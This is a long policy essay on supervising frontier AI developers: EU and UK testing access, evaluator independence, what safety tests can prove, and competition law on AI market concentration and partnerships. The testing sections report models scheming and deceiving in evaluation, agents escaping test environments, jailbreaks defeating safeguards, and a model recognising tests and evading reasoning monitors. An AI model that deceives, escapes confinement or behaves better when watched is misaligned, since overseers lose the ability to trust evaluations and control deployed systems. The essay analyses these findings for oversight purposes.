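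The exemption in Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached the real world by accident, and their developers hadn't set out to test them there, so it would be hard to argue that the exception applies.

The Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the matter. If the companies' reading prevails, the AI Office can still demand documents about models on the market, but it may have to rely on developers to volunteer information about what happens in their laboratories before a model reaches the market.

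### Testing by invitation

The UK's AI Security Institute gained access to advanced models before the AI Office gained its powers, but only because developers agreed to provide it. In one of its best-documented tests, the institute and its American counterpart examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. They reported in November that jailbreaks routinely defeated the version of the safeguards they had tested.

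Anthropic may still have been right to release it. Other models had similar weaknesses, and a jailbreak matters less if the model can't provide much dangerous help. But the decision belonged to Anthropic. A voluntary tester can tell the company what it found, inform ministers and perhaps publish a report, but it can't order a delay or insist on seeing the next model.

Private evaluators have even less leverage, since they have no government behind them. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived people so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release. Anthropic broadly agreed about the early version, said that later training had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. The arrangement worked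 well here because Apollo found a serious fault while Anthropic could still correct it, but it also depended on Anthropic's willingness to publish an embarrassing result.

The non-profit METR, which measures how well AI agents complete long tasks, accepted stricter terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. This was valuable because an evaluator that sees only a model's answers can easily miss why it gave them. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account, but they couldn't know whether it had changed the report.

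| | AI Office | AI Security Institute | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Compulsory, potentially including weights and internal systems | By agreement with the developer | By agreement or contract with the developer |
| Publication | Commission decides, but must protect business secrets | Depends partly on what was agreed | Developer may require approval |
| If the developer disagrees | Commission can request measures and impose fines | Institute can advise the developer and the government | Evaluator can advise, criticise or stop working with the developer |

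Voluntary access has advantages. A developer may show a trusted evaluator an unfinished model that it would keep from a regulator for as long as possible, and its engineers may speak more freely if nobody is collecting evidence for a fine. The AI Office could combine voluntary access with regulatory oversight through its questions about outside evaluators. A developer could still choose its own evaluators but would have to tell the office what access they received and what it did with their advice.

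British politicians have begun to question these arrangements. On 13 October 2026 a House of Commons committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of both companies, as well as Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about how they worked with the AI Security Institute, which gave evidence afterwards. In the UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the chair, Liam Byrne, said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

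### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who can explain what it is examining. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

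The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what rules they had agreed to. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Companies need such rules because details of a model's design or weaknesses could help a competitor or an attacker. But even if OpenAI was entitled to dismiss all three, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

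Existing whistleblower law doesn't fully protect employees who share safety concerns with outside evaluators. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report dangers to the authorities or their managers, but not those who go to a private evaluator such as METR. Lawmakers who want to rely on outside evaluators could extend the protection to these reports, or require developers to agree in writing beforehand on what their staff may tell an evaluator.

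### What a test can prove

Even with full access and candid employees, a regulator would still have to interpret the test results. A bad result is usually more informative than a good one. An agent that breaks out of a test environment shows that it can, but if it stays inside, it may be unable to escape, it may not have tried, or the evaluator may have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

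If an evaluator runs an agent *n* times and every run has the same independent probability *p* of an escape, the chance of seeing no escapes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5% when *p* is no more than about 3/*n*. A thousand runs without an escape are therefore compatible with an escape rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a company that ran the agent a million times could expect 3,000 escapes.

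That calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does at work, which is no longer safe to assume. Tests often look artificial, with invented companies and convenient opportunities to misbehave, and a capable model may notice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding anything, but if it behaves better when it thinks somebody is checking, its good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave with customers.

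Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real use. They can also examine the model's internal activity. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed it, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. An outsider can't repeat such an experiment through a public interface. The AI Office's rules allow it to inspect and change a model's state, so it could do so if it has staff with the necessary skills.

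Regulators also have to make sure that their tests reflect the system in use, because the developer may change the model, add tools or loosen the filters after the evaluation. Each test result should therefore include the exact model version, the tools it had and the safeguards in place, and regulators should repeat important tests after a substantial change.

Another approach is to check the developer's precautions instead of predicting the model's behaviour. An inspector can examine whether a test environment has a route to the internet, whether alarms go off when an agent tries to use it, and how long someone takes to respond. These checks don't depend on whether the model recognises a test. They might also have been more relevant to the summer's incidents than another benchmark score, and they fit the Commission's questions about security.

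### Who does the checking

This work takes skilled staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the AI Office had more than 140 employees before its enforcement powers began, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps, and the scientific panel adds outside expertise.

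The safety unit's forty people may be enough for a few close investigations. Roughly 30 models were above the EU's systemic-risk threshold in 2025, so the unit has more than one person for each. If it doesn't grow, each person would have about four of the 165 models forecast for the end of 2028. Many of those models will be closely related, so the real workload should be lighter. But a single investigation can occupy a team of engineers and lawyers for months, especially if the developer contests it.

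The office already has to choose whom to question. According to Nemko Digital, Virkkunen said the first requests on safety and security did not go to every developer because the Commission had recently held close dialogue with some of them. Informal talks save time for both sides and may be the only practical way to supervise so many models. But developers provide this information without the threat of a fine, and the documents the office received this way from OpenAI and Anthropic were not enough.

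## How concentrated the market is and what competition authorities can do

Only a few companies develop the most capable models. This makes them easier to supervise, and the AI Office can handle some matters through informal talks. But customers may face higher prices, less choice and heavy dependence on one supplier. The British and American competition authorities began studying these risks in 2023 and 2024. They found that large technology companies were gaining influence over developers through investments and supply contracts, which merger law handles less easily than outright purchases.

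### Why the market favours large suppliers

Training is a fixed cost, because the developer pays the same amount whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. Each additional customer lowers the average:

average cost per customer = training cost ÷ number of customers + cost of serving one customer

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $20 a year. In the first year, a developer with 10 million customers has an average cost of $120 per customer, and one with 100 million has an average cost of $30. The larger developer can make a profit by charging $40, but the smaller one would lose $80 per customer at that price.

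The customer numbers are invented, but the training cost is realistic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition authority, includes such figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Developers must pay again for each new generation, so a small customer base is a recurring disadvantage. Complying with safety rules can add to the fixed costs.

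Even a developer with money may struggle to get chips, data and researchers. In 2023 some developers reportedly waited months for servers with AI chips. Companies that own large platforms can train on their users' posts, while others have to scrape data or license it. Skilled researchers are scarce too. *AI Foundation Models* (2024), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), mentions reports that OpenAI offered some of Google's researchers up to $10 million a year.

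Some companies can also reach customers through their existing products. Microsoft put its Copilot assistant into Windows and Office, and Google put Gemini into its office software. An employee who already has an assistant in their word processor has less reason to try a better one elsewhere. The CMA warned that some markets could "tip" to one or a few suppliers, for example if a popular product collects data that improves it. It didn't expect this in every market. A software firm that sends text to a model and gets text back can probably change supplier more easily than someone whose assistant has learned their habits.

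### Concentration in chips, cloud, models and applications

A customer may have dozens of AI products to choose from that all run on one company's chips. Concentration is therefore best measured separately for each layer of the AI market, such as chips or finished products.

| Layer | Main suppliers | What makes entry hard | Signs of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia leads; AMD, Intel and the large cloud companies also design chips | Limited manufacturing capacity, and software written for Nvidia's chips | Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon and Google |
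| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | The cost of data centres, networks and power | OpenAI is building capacity with Oracle and SoftBank |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead; many others offer models | Training costs, data and staff | Open-weight models |
| Applications | Many software firms, alongside the largest technology companies | Customers' attachment to the software they already use | A firm can build on a rented model without training one |

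Chips appear to be the most concentrated part of the market. Programmers write software for Nvidia's processors with its CUDA tools, and switching to another company's chips can mean rewriting that software. About four million developers used CUDA by May 2023, according to a news report that FTC staff cite. Nvidia and AMD also both rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their chips, so a second chip designer doesn't necessarily provide a second source of supply.

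The cloud layer has three very large suppliers, which spend heavily to keep their position. Microsoft's capital expenditure reached $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI.

Concentration is harder to judge among models. The CMA cited a Stanford count of more than 330 known foundation models by March 2024, over 120 of them released in the previous six months or so. That count overstates competition, because most of those models couldn't replace the best ones and one developer can own several.

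Some companies operate in every layer. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and owns the search engine that displays Gemini's answers. This can make a product cheaper and better integrated. It also means a rival developer may have to rent computers from Google, which would prefer its customers to use Gemini.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. For four suppliers with invented shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

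40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal suppliers. Squaring gives the largest firms extra weight, so the firm with 40% of this market contributes more than half of the market's index. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American authorities classed a market as "highly concentrated" if its index was above 1,800.

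If the two smallest suppliers merge, the index rises to 3,400. The increase from a merger is always twice the product of the two firms' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. Partnerships are harder to measure. Suppose the firm with 40% invests in the firm with 20% and becomes its main supplier of computing. If the two still count as separate, the index stays at 3,000. If the investor effectively controls its partner, their combined share is 60% and the index is 4,600. The right figure depends on the contracts and on how people behave under them, which the index doesn't measure.

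The choice of market matters just as much. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of non-paying users may have a small share of what businesses spend on models. Shares based on revenue also don't count use by companies that download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

Good 2026 figures on model suppliers are hard to find, partly because the companies keep them secret. At the companies' request, the CMA removed Anthropic's turnover and the percentages of its computing that came from Amazon and Google from the published merger decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate of five to ten leading American developers allows a rough calculation. The concentration index for *n* equal suppliers is 10,000 ÷ *n*, so the minimum would be between 1,000 and 2,000. Unequal shares would raise the index, and including Chinese competitors could lower it. The calculation is too rough to show whether the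 market exceeds the American threshold.

The best-documented figure from 2026 is about applications. According to the CMA, more than one million British businesses and public-sector organisations use Microsoft's business software (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). This is the number of customers Microsoft can offer Copilot to, not Copilot's market share.

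### The CMA's review

The CMA opened its review on 4 May 2023, after a government White Paper asked British regulators to consider how they could support responsible AI. The review aimed to understand how the market might develop, what opportunities and risks that would bring for competition and consumers, and which principles should guide it (CMA, *AI Foundation Models*, 2023). The CMA took written responses until 2 June, did its own research and published a first report on 18 September. It consulted companies and others in the UK, the US and elsewhere before publishing two updates in April 2024.

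This method let the CMA look at a young market before anyone had proved that a company had broken the law, but the CMA couldn't use the review to order anyone to do anything.

By April 2024 the CMA was worried about three connected risks:

1. Companies that control chips, data or expertise could withhold them from developers that threaten their business.
2. Companies with popular products could steer customers towards their own models, through pre-installation or by bundling a model with other software.
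3. Partnerships could extend the power of companies that are already strong, or remove a potential competitor.

The CMA thought the largest technology companies might have both the means and a motive to limit competition in AI. They controlled important inputs and routes to customers, and AI threatened some of their existing businesses. A search company, for example, could lose users to other companies' chatbots.

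The CMA settled on six principles and urged companies to follow them:

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Access | Developers can get data, computing power and expertise without undue restriction |
| Diversity | A lasting variety of models, ways of releasing them and business models |
| Choice | Customers can decide how to use models and can switch suppliers |
| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive bundling, tying or favouring of a company's own products |
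| Transparency | Customers have enough information about benefits and risks |
| Accountability | Every firm in the supply chain takes responsibility for what it controls |

Most of these principles are hard to disagree with, which limits their use in a dispute. Microsoft could describe Copilot's integration into Office as a convenience, while a rival could call it anti-competitive bundling. The principle of fair dealing includes no test for telling them apart, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty unless it also breaks a law.

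The CMA's review found more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The total is hard to interpret because a partnership can be anything from an agreement to offer a model on a cloud service to an investment of billions of dollars. The CMA also accepted that such deals may be essential for independent developers to succeed.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was more concerned about a deal if one partner already had power over an important input or the markets where people use models, if the models were highly capable, or if one partner gained influence over the other's development work. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had most or all of these features. The CMA was already examining that partnership and promised to use its merger powers more actively.

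### The contracts behind three partnerships

The FTC had better access to the contracts. In January 2024 it used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions, to study three partnerships. The orders went to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. FTC staff published their findings a year later, with these sums from public reports:

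| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment after the latest $4 billion investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in a developer that agrees to spend some of the money on the investor's cloud. Suppose the cloud company invests $4 billion, the developer agrees to spend $3 billion of it on the investor's cloud, and the computing costs $2 billion to supply. The investor's net outlay is $4 billion − $3 billion + $2 billion = $3 billion, and it also has a stake in the developer. Unlike an ordinary investor, a cloud company also has some protection if the developer runs out of money.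 One noted in an internal document that it could then resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

The developers got computing power that they might not have found elsewhere, sometimes at much larger discounts than those advertised to the public. In return, they accepted restrictions. At least one developer effectively couldn't release a new model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it, or offer substantially better models on its own service than on that cloud. Cloud companies also received technical details of the models and information about their partners' finances, even though they were developing competing models.

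Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made little sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. This may be the most worrying detail in the study, because if a partnership leads a rich company not to build its own model, the market loses a competitor without an acquisition. The reluctance was evidently limited, though, since all three cloud companies develop models.

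FTC staff recommended watching whether other developers could still get computing power and engineers, whether the contracts made it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and what the cloud companies did with sensitive information. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in a press release that the partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. The Lexington Institute replied in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* (2025) that the study had found nothing disturbing. Two of the commissioners dissented in part. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, stressed in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that AI could drive innovation, growth and productivity.

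The Lexington Institute's criticism goes too far, because the staff expressly did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Khan's concerns are plausible, but the study can't confirm them because it described what the partnerships might do, without an economic analysis of their actual effects on prices or rivals.

### When a partnership counts as a merger

The CMA examined the same three partnerships under British merger law. It can refer a completed deal for a full investigation only if the deal meets these conditions:

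1. Two businesses have come under common ownership or control. The lowest level that counts is "material influence" over the other company's commercial policy. Above it are "de facto control", which means controlling that policy in practice, and full legal control.
2. The company being acquired has enough turnover in the UK (more than £70 million when the CMA decided the Anthropic cases), or the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service there.
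3. The CMA acts within four months of the deal, or of the important facts coming to light if that is later.

A full investigation would then ask whether the deal substantially reduced competition. None of the three cases got that far.

The CMA decided the Amazon and Anthropic case on the companies' size. *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million and found no market in which the companies reached a 25% share. The CMA therefore never decided whether Amazon's $4 billion investment, its computing contract and its right to be consulted on important business issues amounted to material influence. Less than two months after the decision, Amazon announced another $4 billion investment.

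The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concludes that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, it had no right to a board seat, and its computing and distribution contracts were not exclusive. Google could consult Anthropic's managers about significant business issues, but so could other investors. Anthropic's use of two clouds presumably helped, because a developer that can move work to Amazon is less exposed to pressure from Google. The same arrangement gives Amazon and Google, two of the three largest cloud companies, a financial interest in one of their main competitors.

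Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI was much closer. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, when it invested its first $1 billion. By 2025 it was too late for the CMA to review that change. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) examined whether Microsoft had since gone from material influence to de facto control.

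The CMA opened its investigation after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023 and reappointed him four days later. The episode is mixed evidence on whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The board didn't warn Microsoft before the dismissal, but Microsoft may have played an important part in Altman's return. In January 2025 the companies loosened Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. The CMA gave weight to this change and concluded in March that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy.

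Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove criticised the outcome, saying that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, as TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports. Microsoft said the partnership promoted competition. The outcome is defensible on the evidence about computing, and the CMA said its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

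The CMA didn't think Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI was worth investigating, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. It looked again in early 2023 and decided that Microsoft's level of influence probably hadn't changed. This timing shows a weakness in the law, because by the time the partnership was important enough to investigate, the CMA could no longer review Microsoft's original acquisition of influence.

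Merger law can also be flexible about what counts as a merger. Microsoft hired most of the core team of the developer Inflection and gained access to its intellectual property, and the CMA treated this as a merger, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* (2024). The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection had only a limited presence in the UK.

### Action against powerful firms in 2025 and 2026

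Since 2025 the CMA has had another power, which doesn't depend on a merger. After an investigation of up to nine months, it can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. It can then impose conduct requirements, which are legal duties written for that company (Macfarlanes, *Getting down to business*, 2026). Its first designations covered Google's search business and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google.

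In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended considering strategic market status (SMS) for Microsoft and Amazon in cloud services, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2023). The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to pursue this for the time being. It accepted voluntary commitments from both companies to lower the fees for moving data out, make switching easier and help their clouds work with others, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* (2026). Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) suggests that people will ask whether the authority is underusing its new powers.

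The commitments have not resolved all of the CMA's concerns. In October it said that more could be done to improve choice, and in November it asked cloud developers for evidence about two widely used kinds of tool, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). One kind manages who may use a system, and the other, Kubernetes, runs software across many computers.

The CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Office and Copilot. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed designating Microsoft, and it must decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). It is concerned that Microsoft makes switching too difficult (Woollacott, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, 2026). The proposal covers five activities, and the CMA may later take up AI features, among other subjects (EconoTimes, *CMA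 Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision*, 2026).

The think tank ITIF opposed designation in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026). It considers the category of "business software" too broad and would rely on ordinary antitrust law, which would spare Microsoft from special rules unless somebody proved a breach. But such cases can take years, and by then an assistant bundled with a widely used word processor could be entrenched. Designation doesn't depend on wrongdoing, so the CMA could act earlier, at the risk of restricting an integration that customers like.

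Other authorities have also focused on cloud services and on how AI products reach customers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on powerful digital platforms. In September 2025, in the US government's case against Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google may not make exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app. Phone makers can still install Gemini, but Google can't pay them to exclude alternatives.

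### Evidence of rivalry

Falling prices are some of the best evidence that developers compete. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Better chips and more efficient models explain part of the fall, but a supplier without competitors could have kept more of the savings. These prices are for a fixed level of ability, so they don't show that the best models have become cheap.

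The lead has also been hard to keep. The CMA noted in 2024 that many people still considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the leading model, while Google and Anthropic claimed to match or beat it on some benchmarks. All three companies were still competing at the frontier in 2026.

Open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge. The best open models are some months behind the leaders' models, but a company that summarises customer emails may not care, so it can threaten to leave an expensive supplier. A company that needs the strongest available programming agent would find it harder to make that threat. Open models also need chips and data centres, so they do little to reduce concentration in those markets and may increase demand for Nvidia's products.

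The evidence suggests real competition between models and much less in chips and cloud services. Competition between models could weaken if the companies that control computing or distribution start to favour their own models.

### Choosing a remedy

Merger control can stop a harmful deal before it happens, but the turnover threshold can miss young AI companies because their sales are low. A government could also allow review of any investment above, for example, $1 billion. That would have let the CMA examine Amazon's influence over Anthropic even though Anthropic sold little in the UK. But more reviews would delay funding that independent developers need, and a developer that can't raise it may sell itself to a larger company.

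Duties on access and interoperability are meant to make it easier to leave a supplier. If a company stores two million gigabytes with a cloud provider that charges $0.05 per gigabyte to move data out, leaving costs $100,000, plus the cost of rewriting any software. Abolishing the fee is simple and easy to check. Making one cloud's tools work with another's takes much longer, and the regulator needs engineers who can tell a real technical obstacle from an excuse. A duty to share scarce chips would be harder still, because someone would have to set the price and decide who gets them first.

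Designation suits a company with lasting power over something its rivals need, such as an operating system or widely used office software. It suits AI models less well while the top-ranked model keeps changing. A rule requiring Microsoft to let customers replace Copilot with another assistant could help several developers, without the CMA having to predict which will have the best model.

Governments can also provide computing power themselves. A public cluster with 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take more than 15 months to train one model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and could do nothing else in the meantime. It could instead support hundreds of smaller projects, including academic research and independent testing. Public computing on that scale would therefore help universities far more than anyone trying to compete with OpenAI or Google. The government would also probably still be buying the chips from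 Nvidia.

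## Whether rules on developers protect large firms

Competition authorities want more companies to be able to build models, but safety rules make building one more expensive. Critics of these rules argue that they protect companies already in the market:

1. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a small developer pays about as much as a large one.
2. The large developer can spread that cost over more revenue.
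3. Some small developers therefore leave the market or never enter it.
4. Large developers benefit from this, so they support the rules.

The usual name for this is "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined a federal law on the most advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture. Sacks wrote that compliance involves "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models, and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

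Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, had said something similar in September. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) quotes him as saying that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Some supporters of regulation are also wary. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to go public.

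Amodei had answered the charge in August, in an exchange with a critic on X. He said that equating regulation with regulatory capture was oversimplified, and that the effect depends on what the regulation contains. According to Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic designs its proposals to hold back the leading developers.

### What a $10 million rule costs

Suppose a law costs every developer it covers $10 million a year. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue, first with no exemption and then with an exemption for developers whose revenue is $500 million or less. California and New York use this threshold for their heaviest duties.

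| Developer's revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $50 million | 20% | Nothing |

Without the exemption, the smallest developer's burden would be a hundred times the largest one's, but the exemption gives the smallest developer an advantage instead. It also creates a problem at the revenue threshold. A developer whose revenue grows from $495 million to $505 million takes on a cost equal to the full $10 million increase. Lawmakers could soften this by phasing in the duties, though a fast-growing AI company would probably pass the threshold anyway.

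Sacks's objection about custom models is much stronger against a law that covers every model than against one that covers only frontier models. If a developer had to pay $2 million to test each model, a company with one model could afford it, but a company that made 30 custom versions for its customers would pay $60 million. California's compute threshold excludes most custom models, and the EU's one-third rule exempts most companies that only fine-tune models.

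The EU's basic duties have no revenue exemption, so they also apply to small companies that train their own general-purpose models, apart from the open-source exception. Exempting small developers would answer the argument that the rules protect large firms, but the rules would then miss some dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models.

### Whether the cost keeps companies out

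Spending $10 million on compliance adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion frontier training run, and a start-up that can raise $1 billion can probably raise another $10 million. Chips and data centres are much larger obstacles.

Delay may matter more than paperwork. If investors expect a return of 10% a year, a compulsory 90-day wait before release costs about $25 million on a $1 billion model. An established developer can keep selling its previous model in the meantime, but a newcomer has nothing to sell. A limit on how fast the best models may improve would instead give slower rivals time to catch up, but if it stopped every company at the same level, nobody could overtake the leader by building a better model.

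Not all large developers favour regulation. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, although it could easily have afforded to comply. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal law, and that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. This is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, but Anthropic could still benefit from a rule that Amodei proposed for other reasons. Whether a rule keeps out competitors depends on its costs and exemptions, which lawmakers can examine without knowing anyone's motives.

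### What exempt firms still face

Few small AI companies train large models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* finds that most agents run on models from a few suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Even if a law exempts the company that builds an agent, the model supplier can pass its own costs and duties on to that company by contract.

The price increase would usually be small. A supplier with $5 billion in revenue could recover $10 million by raising prices by 0.2%, so a start-up that spends $2 million a year on access would pay another $4,000. Other contract terms could cost the start-up more. A supplier might require it to check its customers' identities, record their queries, submit to security audits or cover the supplier's losses if somebody misuses the model. A start-up can rarely negotiate these terms, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has criticised developers'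 freedom to push liability onto their customers. Lawmakers who want an exemption to work would also have to limit what suppliers can demand.

### Published cost estimates

Few estimates of compliance costs exist for general-purpose models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get around the EU's AI Act, cites two earlier estimates for AI systems and models more broadly, which suggest that compliance could cost up to €400,000 or add up to 17% to development costs.

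The paper presents €400,000 and 17% as two ways of describing the same burden, but they agree only for a project that costs about €2.4 million to develop. For a €1 billion model, €400,000 would be 0.04% of the cost, while 17% would be €170 million. The difference matters for the capture argument because a fixed €400,000 would fall hardest on small developers, while a 17% charge would take the same share from everyone. Both figures are upper limits, and neither should be used to predict what a frontier developer will pay for adversarial testing or for securing its weights. The AI Office and the American states could collect better figures by asking developers what they spend on each duty.

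### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began to enforce on 25 May 2018, offers evidence of how a costly rule can affect competition. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used. These vendors supply tools for tasks such as showing advertisements and measuring traffic, and many collect personal data.

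In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15%. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors than the others, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that used personal data and from the growing relative shares of those owned by Facebook and Google.

Johnson and colleagues suggest two reasons why a privacy law might favour large vendors: they have more resources for compliance, and websites may prefer them because their products are better. Only the first reason is the fixed-cost argument. A website that decides to use fewer vendors may keep the best ones, even if compliance costs the small vendors nothing.

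Johnson and colleagues also found that the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but that the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely. The threat of enforcement may have kept websites with the large vendors.

The comparison between the GDPR and AI rules is limited. The GDPR applied to small vendors as well as large ones, whereas the heaviest American AI duties exempt small developers. A website can remove an advertising tool quickly, but a hospital that has built its record system around a model can't replace it in a week. The study also measured which existing vendors websites chose, so it would miss companies that never start because of a rule, which might be the main effect of a rule on AI developers.

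The GDPR experience is most relevant to how customers choose suppliers. A bank that buys a model may ask every supplier for a safety framework and an outside evaluation, because its lawyers have seen those documents from the largest developers. A small developer without them could lose the sale even if the law exempts it. Standard forms, such as the one in the EU's Code of Practice, might help small developers by showing how much documentation is enough.

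### Supervising a few developers

Concentration can also make regulation easier. The UK government made this point in 2024, when it considered duties for the developers of the most capable models. An agency can get to know the engineers at five companies, inspect their security and notice when one reports much less than the others, which it could not do with five hundred companies.

A regulator may hesitate to act against a company that many organizations depend on, as governments have with very large banks. Suppose that hospitals, banks and a tax authority all use one model, and the regulator finds that it can help people break into computer networks. Withdrawing the model would reduce that danger but might also stop appointments and payments immediately. The regulator might instead accept a promise to fix the problem, and a developer that expects this has less reason to fix it early.

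The regulator would have more options if it could order the developer to switch off one ability or return to an earlier version. It could also require hospitals and banks to keep a tested replacement from another supplier. Changes that competition authorities want for other reasons, such as lower costs for switching cloud providers, would make a threat to withdraw a model more credible.

### When agreeing to slow down breaks the law

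The leading developers could slow down without a new law if they all agreed to. Each has a reason to want an agreement, since pausing alone mostly helps its rivals. But agreements among rivals to supply less are highly suspect under competition law.
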